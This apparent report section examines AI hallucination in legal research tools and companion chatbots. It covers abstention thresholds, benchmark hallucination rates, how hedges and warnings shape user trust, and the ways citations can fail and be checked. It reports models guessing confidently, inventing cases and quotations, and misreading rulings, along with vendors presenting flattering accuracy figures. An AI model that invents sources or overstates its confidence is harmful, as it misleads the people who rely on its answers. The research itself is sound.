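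With few exceptions, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check they still abstained far too rarely, which explains the negative scores mentioned earlier at penalties of 3 and 9. A score below zero with a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model chose to give were right. A well-calibrated model that followed the rule would answer only when it had a more than 90% chance of being right, so its average accuracy would be comfortably above 90%.

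The check is only a partial remedy. On plain questions, it cut Gemini's errors from about 28% to about 9%, but right answers also fell from 71% to 61%. The resulting score is about 0.34 with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, and about −0.2 with a penalty of 9. So on these questions, even the best of the four models, with the check but no stated penalty, would have fallen short of the standard a cautious maker might set for a legal tool.

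A smaller test in the same paper shows how much one sentence can change a model's behaviour. When Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini the questions plainly, it answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. When they told it that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly, and abstained on 1.5%. Per 100 questions, the instruction added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones. An operator could accidentally cause a similar change with a line telling a companion always to have an answer.

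### What a role label leaves out

In these tests the researchers told the models how an error would be scored. Most operators would rather write "You are a legal research assistant", which doesn't state a penalty. The model then has to infer from the label that inventing a case is a serious error, decide how serious, turn that into a threshold, and apply it to each answer. The four models struggled with the last step even when the researchers had done the others for them.

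Evidence on whether models can do the other steps is mixed. The models that Lei and colleagues tested ranked errors much as people did, so a model could perhaps connect a legal label with high stakes. But most improved more when plainly reminded that they could refuse than when they assessed the risk themselves. An operator would probably get more caution by writing "If you are not sure a case exists, do not name it" than by describing the assistant as an eminent lawyer.

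Labeling a model an expert could even make it less cautious. In the text that models learn from, experts mostly give answers, and a model playing a confident barrister may treat confidence as part of the role. Under the October 2025 rules, it could reasonably interpret that description as overriding the guideline on uncertainty. A request for brief answers carries a similar risk, because the model could easily cut a caveat such as "check whether the law has changed".

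Accuracy alone is a bad way to test whether a label helps. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by almost six percentage points when the researchers told it to guess, although the instruction gave it no new information. If an "expert" label produced the same rise, a company might conclude that its product had become more reliable when it was only guessing more often. A useful test would put the same questions to the same model under each label and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. If the legal label reduced wrong answers while losing only a few right ones, the model would be adjusting in the way a buyer expects.

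Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that plain questions have one advantage as tests, which is that real users rarely state how sure they want an assistant to be. They suggest that plain questions could test whether a model recognises a serious error on its own, if each question carried a suitable penalty. This ability matters more in a product sold to the public than obeying a stated threshold, because a tenant asking about the rent will not state one.

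### How far general-purpose assistants differ

When nobody gives a model a threshold, its training determines how often it guesses, and current models differ greatly. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual recall questions in fields including law, health and business. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

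Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to about 4%. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. An operator could build a companion or a legal tool on either of these general-purpose models, so the choice of model may affect how often an assistant invents answers more than anything the operator writes in its instructions.

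Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all its answers. These two shares can differ widely, as they do for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At maximum effort, it has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score in effect deducts one point for each wrong answer, so the model must get about 12% of the questions wrong and abstain or answer partially on about 9%. Its hallucination rate is then 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%, close to Astra's. Yet only about 13% of its right and wrong answers combined are wrong.

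A model also doesn't need much knowledge to have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the test, 8%, and judging by its name it has only 1.7 billion parameters, very few for a language model. A model that declined every question would score 0%. Buyers need to see accuracy beside the hallucination rate, and for a legal tool they should look at the results for law, which Artificial Analysis publishes separately.

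Developers' own figures can be harder to interpret. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model, at first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Within about three hours, OpenAI had changed that figure to 2% and the one for Astra's predecessor from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance users would get. The 2% and the 59% are both called "hallucination rate", but they come from different measurements of different versions.

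Models have improved quickly on this kind of test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, led by Gemini 3 Pro at 13. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a revised set of questions, after the firm removed those that had become too easy, so the real gain is probably larger. Leaving partial answers aside, about 87% of the answers it gives are right, which is enough for a penalty of 3 in the open-rubric experiment but not for the strictest threshold, a penalty of 9. This assumes it would answer just as readily under the higher penalty, and a model that adjusted well would do better.

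When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models should never make up facts, though attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software features. This is an argument for varying the standard by task. But an operator with a particular penalty in mind can also adjust by choosing a different model.

An imaginary cautious model that gets only 40 of 100 questions right but has Argon's 4% hallucination rate would give about 2.4 wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the cautious model about 38, but with a penalty of 9, Claude scores −29 and the cautious model about 18. They tie at a penalty of about 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.8. If these were the only models available and neither adjusted to its instructions, a company should build its companion on Claude, which knows more. It should use the cautious model,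 which declines to answer more often, for a tool whose users would file an invented case with a court.

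## How hedges, warnings and product labels affect what users believe

A model's caution is of limited use if users can't see it. The tenant sees only the answer, perhaps with a notice below it and a product name above it, and has to guess from these how likely the case is to exist.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people make that guess. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer letter. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own short answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". Users don't normally see these numbers. The 301 participants, all in the United States, saw only the question and the model's explanation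 of its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, all now old models.

With the models' ordinary explanations, people were much worse calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. People also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, while participants' confidence was higher for it only about 59% or 60% of the time (chance is 50%). The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that people did not get from the explanations.

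The study's design may explain part of the overconfidence. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who expected a model's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People might therefore trust a research aid that writes three paragraphs more than a companion that gives the same answer in one line.

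Showing users a model's stated confidence does not necessarily keep them from becoming overconfident, because an inflated figure can inflate their own confidence. In the experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who saw a model's answer became more accurate, going from 63% to 69%, but their confidence rose more, from about 67% to 78%. In another group, who also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose from about 62% to 70% and confidence from about 69% to 85%, leaving them overconfident by about 15 percentage points.

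People also interpret confidence percentages differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Eight interviews can't show how common each interpretation is, but a tenant who thought "85% confident" meant the answer had already been checked would skip the check that the number should prompt.

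### Hedges on a single claim

Phrases such as "I'm not sure" change what people believe. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and participants' confidence fell at each step. The researchers then kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. But this selection only simulated an assistant whose hedges were consistently reliable. No participant used one, and people who did might learn to pay more attention to its hedges.

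Matching the hedges to the model's confidence did not make the participants' own answers more accurate. The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. In the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge is more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

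In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), participants in a trivia task could accept a model's answer or look it up. They relied on the answer 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the difference between "fairly" and "pretty" may be due to chance. The difference between "I'm sure" and "I'm not sure" is far too large to be chance.

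Kim, Liao and colleagues studied hedges in a search engine for medical questions, which expressed doubt either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally. According to Warren and colleagues, the hedges affected both trust and reliance, but people's reactions depended heavily on the phrasing. An operator that replaces "I'm not sure" with smoother wording might therefore change how many users check the answers.

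A hedge can also show the user what to check. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes an experiment in which people used an AI search tool to choose between cars. The tool tended to report a very small cargo space for a large SUV because it used the figure for the seats up instead of down. When the tool flagged particular measurements as low-confidence, people asked follow-up questions about them and made more accurate choices. On routine tasks, where the tool was mostly right, the flags made little difference to accuracy. A legal tool could similarly flag only the case reference as doubtful.

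More detailed marking of uncertainty isn't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing a model's uncertainty. On a five-point scale, people's average confidence in their own final answers was 4.25 in the baseline group, 4.09 when the display gave uncertainty for the whole answer, and 3.96 when it gave uncertainty for each relation stated in the answer. Marking individual words or parts of words had no clear effect. People were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, but the gap was about the same in every group, so the displays lowered confidence without making it a better guide to whether the model was right.

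In the largest of these experiments, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot exchange each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine, in which the chatbot was either right or wrong. Some versions carried a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or a sentence about how much sources agreed. These indicators slightly changed people's opinion of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The study measured how people rated the chatbot, not whether they checked its answers, and participants could not learn from a single exchange whether the indicators were reliable.

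### Notices that never change

A standing notice, such as ChatGPT's "can make mistakes" line, appears beside every answer. It would look the same under *Rakusen* and under an invented Court of Appeal decision, so it can make the tenant warier in general but doesn't help them tell which case is real.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis that the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Students who saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who saw no warning.

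The title slightly overstates the result. Given the margin of error, the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a changed diagnosis. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people in earlier studies gave to advice, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. A tenant with no legal training might start out more trusting. Because the cases were ambiguous, the experiment doesn't show whether changing a diagnosis was a mistake.

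In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed, though such warnings are among the easiest for a company to add. They describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. In another, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. "This assistant often gets case references wrong" would probably help the tenant more than "AI can make mistakes". A sentence in the terms of use, like Copilot's "entertainment purposes" clause, presumably does less than either, since few people will have read it.

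Some warnings appear in the answer itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often models included a disclaimer saying that they were not medical professionals or not qualified to give medical advice. They asked each model 500 patient questions, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model they tested. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The mix of models changed from year to year, but the rate also fell among OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

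For medical images, the paper reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images, and a simple average over the four 2025 models is about 10%. That is still a large fall from 2023, but much smaller than the reported one.

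Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, because they considered it different from a statement about the model's limits. Many of the answers without a disclaimer may therefore still have told the patient to see a doctor. They also used the models through programming interfaces, where a notice on ChatGPT's own screen would not appear. The researchers want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. Adapting them seems more valuable than including them in every answer, given how little fixed warnings have achieved elsewhere. Disclaimers were oddly distributed in the 2022 results, appearing in 80.7% of the answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication and drug interactions.

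### Does a specialist label raise trust?

Few experiments have directly tested whether people trust an AI product more, and check it less, when its maker presents it as a specialist. The best recent one found no such effect, although critics of AI marketing often assume it exists.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, asked 1,502 American adults to read conversations in which a fictional person sought health advice, for instance about chest discomfort. Depending on the group, the advice came from a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, which the researchers described as not purpose-built for clinical use. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. The differences between the two AI sources, both in credibility and in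 how strongly people thought the patient should follow the advice, were well within chance. The researchers removed everyone who couldn't correctly name the source, so a failure to notice the label doesn't explain this result.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that fitted common sense scored 3.46 and advice that went against it scored 3.12, although both were accurate. The tenant may therefore find an invented case that supports the obvious answer more credible than a real one that supports a surprising answer.

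The experiment is a limited test of marketing because it compared an unknown product with a famous one, and ChatGPT's reputation may have made up for its lack of a specialist label. A fairer test would market the same unfamiliar assistant under two descriptions. The participants also rated advice meant for someone else, none of it false, and could not check it. People who were sceptical of doctors did respond to the label. They tended to think the AI nurse more competent, but not ChatGPT.

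Older research points the other way. In Koh and Sundar's (2010) *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents*, 124 people shopped for wine online, and specialist labels on the site, its automated shopping agent and even the computer affected their trust and how long they took to decide. In their second wine experiment, *Heuristic Versus Systematic Processing of Specialist Versus Generalist Sources in Online Media*, 140 people trusted the website, the agent and the product descriptions more when the agent was a specialist. But a wine shop's recommendation agent in 2010 was very different from an assistant that answers questions on any subject, and people may since have come to regard general chatbots as competent at nearly everything.

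Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the one related test of the companion role, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*. They showed people videos of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In a first study of 470 people, those who watched the companion video were more inclined to think that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. A second study of 604 people, nine months later, replicated this result and also found that people who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. The videos described language models in general and did not advertise a product, so they are at best a rough stand-in for marketing.

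If a label did raise trust, that would matter here only if trust reduced checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who generally trusted chatbots more did less checking outside the chatbot, and were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. This is a correlation, and the researchers measured trust after the task, which might have affected it. Blanchard and colleagues argue that marketing can suppress the scepticism that a disclaimer is meant to raise, but they present this as an open question and say research has neglected the effect of branded interfaces. Some lawyers facing a judge have blamed a vendor's assurances for their failure to check, which is plausible, but they had a reason to shift the blame.

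The claim that marketing raises reliance is therefore believable but barely tested. The result for the AI nurse also makes a looser standard for companions harder to defend. In the one large experiment that compared them, people took a general chatbot's answers no less seriously than a specialist's.

### What too much hedging costs

Even if hedges on particular claims work and fixed notices mostly don't, users seem to want hedges more for some uses than for others. Warren and colleagues asked 1,000 American chatbot users how important it was to know when a chatbot lacked confidence. For legal matters, 77% called it important, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role play and games.

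A common worry is that people will stop reading hedges they see all the time. The weak results for standing notices fit this, but nobody has shown it for hedges within answers. The experiments lasted for one exchange, three cases or 40 questions, which is too short to show how people respond to hedges after seeing them for a month.

There is better evidence that hedging makes people discard good answers. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the task, but generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the advice. Warren and colleagues also cite research in which highlighting uncertain passages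 led people to reject more correct answers.

The reliance rates from the trivia task indicate roughly how large the loss is. The hypothetical model used earlier is perfectly calibrated, with 95% confidence in 60 answers, 70% in 25 and 30% in 15. In the last row of the table, its answers include the phrase "I'm sure" in the first group, "I'm pretty sure" in the second and "I'm not sure" in the third.

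| Wording | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on | Answers looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure" every time | 69.5 | 18.5 | 12 |
| "I'm not sure" every time | 3.2 | 0.8 | 96 |
| Matched to confidence | 59.4 | 7.0 | 33.6 |

Constant hedging prevents nearly all the harm, but the user has to look up 96 answers, about 76 of which were right. If an error loses 3 points and an answer the user looks up scores zero, the three policies score about 14, 1 and 39. These figures assume that people react to the phrases in real use as they did in a trivia game. If they learned that the assistant says "I'm not sure" about everything, they would probably start to ignore the phrase, and constant hedging would let through as many errors as constant confidence.

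Makers also fear that users will leave for a rival that sounds more confident. The evidence is indirect. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found AI search more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to worse decisions. In another, by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), explanations made answers seem better, led people to ask fewer follow-up questions, and increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers. Neither experiment let people choose between a cautious assistant and a confident one.

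Users may also punish an assistant for being confidently wrong. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed found a correct answer labeled low-confidence confusing but acceptable. They thought a wrong answer labeled high-confidence was much worse, and one said, "I would probably not use AI again." But users can only react this way to errors they discover. A lawyer whose opponent looks up every citation will soon find out that a tool makes things up, while someone chatting with a companion may never find out. Fabrication therefore probably does the least commercial harm to products whose users check the least.

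## Citation standards in research and legal tools

Research and legal tools cite sources for much of what they write so that users can catch errors before relying on them. But a citation can fail in several ways, some much harder to notice than others.

### How a citation can fail

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the false citations in American court filings into five types. The table applies these types to the rent question and adds a sixth, a source that is no longer good authority.

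| Failure | Example | What a check involves |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | An invented Court of Appeal decision | Looking up the reference |
| The name and reference do not match | *Rakusen* with the number of a case about care proceedings | Looking up the reference and comparing names |
| The quotation is not in the source | Words that the justices never wrote | Searching the judgment for the words |
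| The page or paragraph is wrong | A paragraph about the facts, cited for the ruling | Reading that paragraph |
| The source does not support the claim | *Rakusen*, cited to show that a tenant can pursue the owner | Reading the judgment |
| The source is no longer good authority | *Rakusen*, cited for an offence in June 2026 | Finding later law and comparing dates |

Software can run the first three checks with little computing power if it has the full text of the judgments. A search for a quotation must allow for omitted words and changed capitals, but it takes no knowledge of law. The other three checks require a person or a model to understand both the claim and the source. Legal publishers help with the last one by marking cases that later courts have overruled. On Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, a red flag means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point,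 but the reader still has to work out which one.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should check both whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim for the right place, date and court. The outdated use of *Rakusen* would fail such a test.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, consider misgrounded citations potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. The earlier calculation about users who check answers supports this view. A lawyer who looks up every case but reads few of them will catch nearly all the invented ones and miss most of the misgrounded ones, so the effective penalty for a misgrounded citation is much higher than for an invented one.

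### From the question to the checked link

Legal research tools commonly use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. If databases store references more reliably than neural networks, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, this design should prevent many invented cases, because the model can copy a case's name and number from a retrieved document. But errors can still enter at every step.

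The tool first searches its database, often for documents whose text resembles the question. The tenant's question resembles *Rakusen*, so the search will probably find that case, but it may miss the 2025 Act that changed the rule. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, made by the publisher LexisNexis, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials. The tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Sometimes the search itself requires legal reasoning. One exam question described a plane crash and asked whether the court should dismiss the claim against the airline. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI fetched material on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases instead of material on negligence.

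The model then writes an answer from the documents and may misread them. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The Court held the opposite. In another answer, the tool presented a company's announcement as the court's own position, though the judge had only described the announcement.

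Next, the tool links its claims to sources. It can do this as it writes, or in a second pass that looks for a document to fit each finished sentence. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool used a second pass and left out red-flagged cases, because it sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. A lawyer who saw the red flag would have known to distrust the rule.

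Finally, the tool can check its own citations by confirming that each case exists, searching for the quotations, looking for red flags, and using a second model to check whether the passage supports the claim. Some errors would pass most of these checks. For example, Lexis+ AI described a rule about car searches from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is a real case about the same rule, but it overturned *Arturo D.*, so only a check that involves reading the judgment would reveal the error.

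### The 2024 tests of legal tools

These examples come from the first preregistered test of AI tools for legal research. Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, registered 202 questions before testing so that they could not later select the ones that produced errors. They had already tried one question, however, and they reworded a few during the test. Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exams, 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

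The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They called a response incomplete if the tool refused to answer or answered correctly without citations. They graded the answers by hand. A further grader independently scored 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
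|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered without access to any documents, hallucinated more often than all three legal tools. But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of their advantage therefore came from leaving more questions unanswered. The comparison may also have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary".

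Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more room for an error. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with its error rate per word unchanged, about 26% would have contained an error. On that rough estimate, length explains about half of the gap between the two products' error rates. Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw mainly needed better reasoning. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's.

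*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) misreports the range of 17% to 33% as the rate of fabricated citations, but the range covers all false statements and misgrounded citations. Magesh and colleagues found outright fabrication only occasionally, as when Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. They also deliberately chose difficult questions and did not present the rates as estimates of how often the tools fail in everyday use.

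The companies objected to the study. The legal technology blog LawSites (2024) reported that the first version covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool, because Thomson Reuters had refused several requests for access. Practical Law is a collection of guides, checklists and templates. In a statement that LawSites published, Thomson Reuters said that researching primary law was "not its intended use" and that the Practical Law tool would understandably do badly at it. But Magesh and colleagues read the company's marketing as offering Practical Law for general legal research, so the two sides disagreed about the product's advertised role. A law firm's head of knowledge services also tried one of the paper's example questions on the Westlaw tool and got the right answer.

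Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which was the right one for the job, and they tested it in May 2024. It answered accurately about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, said that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate, that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly, and that an upgrade in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems. The company advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Pfeifer explained that "linked" meant the user could open the source. If the tool could not validate a citation, it showed the citation without a link. By that definition, a linked citation to *Lopez* would presumably count as hallucination-free.

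### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, calls the study "old and outdated". He says that both legal and general tools are much better now, but he rejects the claim that newer tools never hallucinate. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study did not cover two newer products, LexisNexis's Protégé and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), an appeals court found false quotations attributed to real authorities in a brief prepared with CoCounsel.

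The closest successor is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. On the questions they answered, the specialist products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They averaged six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid law. ChatGPT searched the open web, while the specialist products often searched only their own databases.

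A control group of lawyers, working without generative AI, scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the four products. But most of the products, and the lawyers, did much worse on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction. Vals AI also told the products which body of law to search, which made retrieval easier than it would be for a tenant who doesn't know where to look.

All the market leaders were missing from Vals AI's legal research report, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores therefore probably make the industry look better than it is, since a company with poor results has good reason to withdraw.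 At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

The rate at which ChatGPT models invent case citations fell sharply and then rose again. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models released between late 2023 and late 2025, each the default for free users in its time. They looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted those where the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. The rate was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and less famous ones. Citing less famous cases does not explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases of all. Stronger models have come out since, so 6.57% may not describe current products.

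For research outside law, Verma cites two 2026 papers, one by Rao and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues, as evidence that leading models still invent web addresses for their sources.

If models keep producing false citations, developers might use other models to catch them. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from court opinions and briefs and altered some of them. The easy version replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, and the hard version changed only the page number. The models received the text of the cited page, so they did not have to search for it. All 14 model set-ups caught at least 93% of the wrong cases, but in court opinions they caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. They tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic even when it did not support the claim.

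When allowed to reason at length, GPT-5.4 caught 60% of citations to wrong pages in court opinions, up from 49%. Telling models to check that the cited page supported the claim also helped, but made them reject more good citations. Some of the missed errors may not have been errors, since a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Legal analysts who judged a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

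Liu and colleagues set a harder task by making AI agents find the sources themselves. They took excerpts from appellate briefs filed before 2022, when AI text was unlikely, and inserted errors into half of them. They also added 300 model-written summaries of rulings. The best agent at finding errors, built on GPT-5, caught 84% overall. It caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. The agents often couldn't check page numbers because free databases omit them for many cases. In Verma's test, the models had the page and still misjudged it, so better access would solve only part of the problem.

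Only 41% of the passages that the GPT-5 agent flagged contained an inserted error. For Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, the figure was 76%, but it found only 63% of the errors. Real briefs probably contain fewer errors than these excerpts, so a larger share of the warnings would be false. Still, the agents found more than ten typos in citations that the original authors had missed.

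### What each role could require

The least demanding standard would be that an assistant names only sources it has retrieved. A chat companion could explain the rule on rent repayment orders from memory but would leave out the case name unless a search had found it. This would also suppress real cases that the model remembers correctly. At GPT-5.1's rate, it would remove about 93 real citations for every 7 false ones. Citing from memory is justified only if the chance that the citation is real is above a threshold, which is 90% if a false citation does 9 times as much harm as a real one does good, and 95% if it does 19 times as much. At 93%, the retrieval rule is too strict in the first case and justified in the second. The 93% figure overstates the model's reliability, since a real case may not support the claim. The companion can keep most of the real citations by looking up each case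 it recalls before showing the name to the user.

That lookup takes little effort, but its results depend on the database. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that a lookup on CourtListener, a free American collection of judgments, did not return. The GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged 25% of them as false, and one built on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. An assistant that deleted every case it couldn't find would delete many real ones. It would do better to mark such cases "not found" so that the user can look them up.

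A research aid could also match every quotation to its source. If the words were missing, it would remove the quotation or replace it with a paraphrase. Matching takes almost no time but requires the full text, and about 20% of the judgments that Liu and colleagues' agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The aid would therefore have to drop some genuine quotations or mark them as unchecked. This standard would have caught the director's false paragraph from the hotel-room appeal and the kind of false quotations in *Farris*. It would not catch a correct quotation that the tool had misinterpreted.

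For a legal tool, the standard could also require that the cited passage support the claim and still be good law. Checking this takes far more work. The GPT-5 agent took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, or four to five per citation, and reached its 30-step limit on 30% of the excerpts. At that rate, the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected, which has more than 1,000 citations, would take over 4,000 steps.

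False alarms also take up the lawyer's time. Suppose a brief has 100 citations and five of them point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about two of the five and wrongly flag about four of the 95 good ones. GPT-4o would catch three and wrongly flag 33, so the lawyer would have to read 36 flagged passages to find three errors. Both models would miss some errors, so the lawyer would still have to read the passages they didn't flag.

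A strict standard also favours companies that own large databases. CourtListener does not show whether a case is still good law, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 for a search. People without a lawyer are the least likely to have access. In Canada, the free public database CanLII has nearly all judgments since 2001, which would make the same standard much easier to meet. Restricting a tool to a small set of trusted documents is cheaper but reduces coverage. Ask Practical Law AI drew only on articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, which largely explains why 62% of its answers were incomplete.

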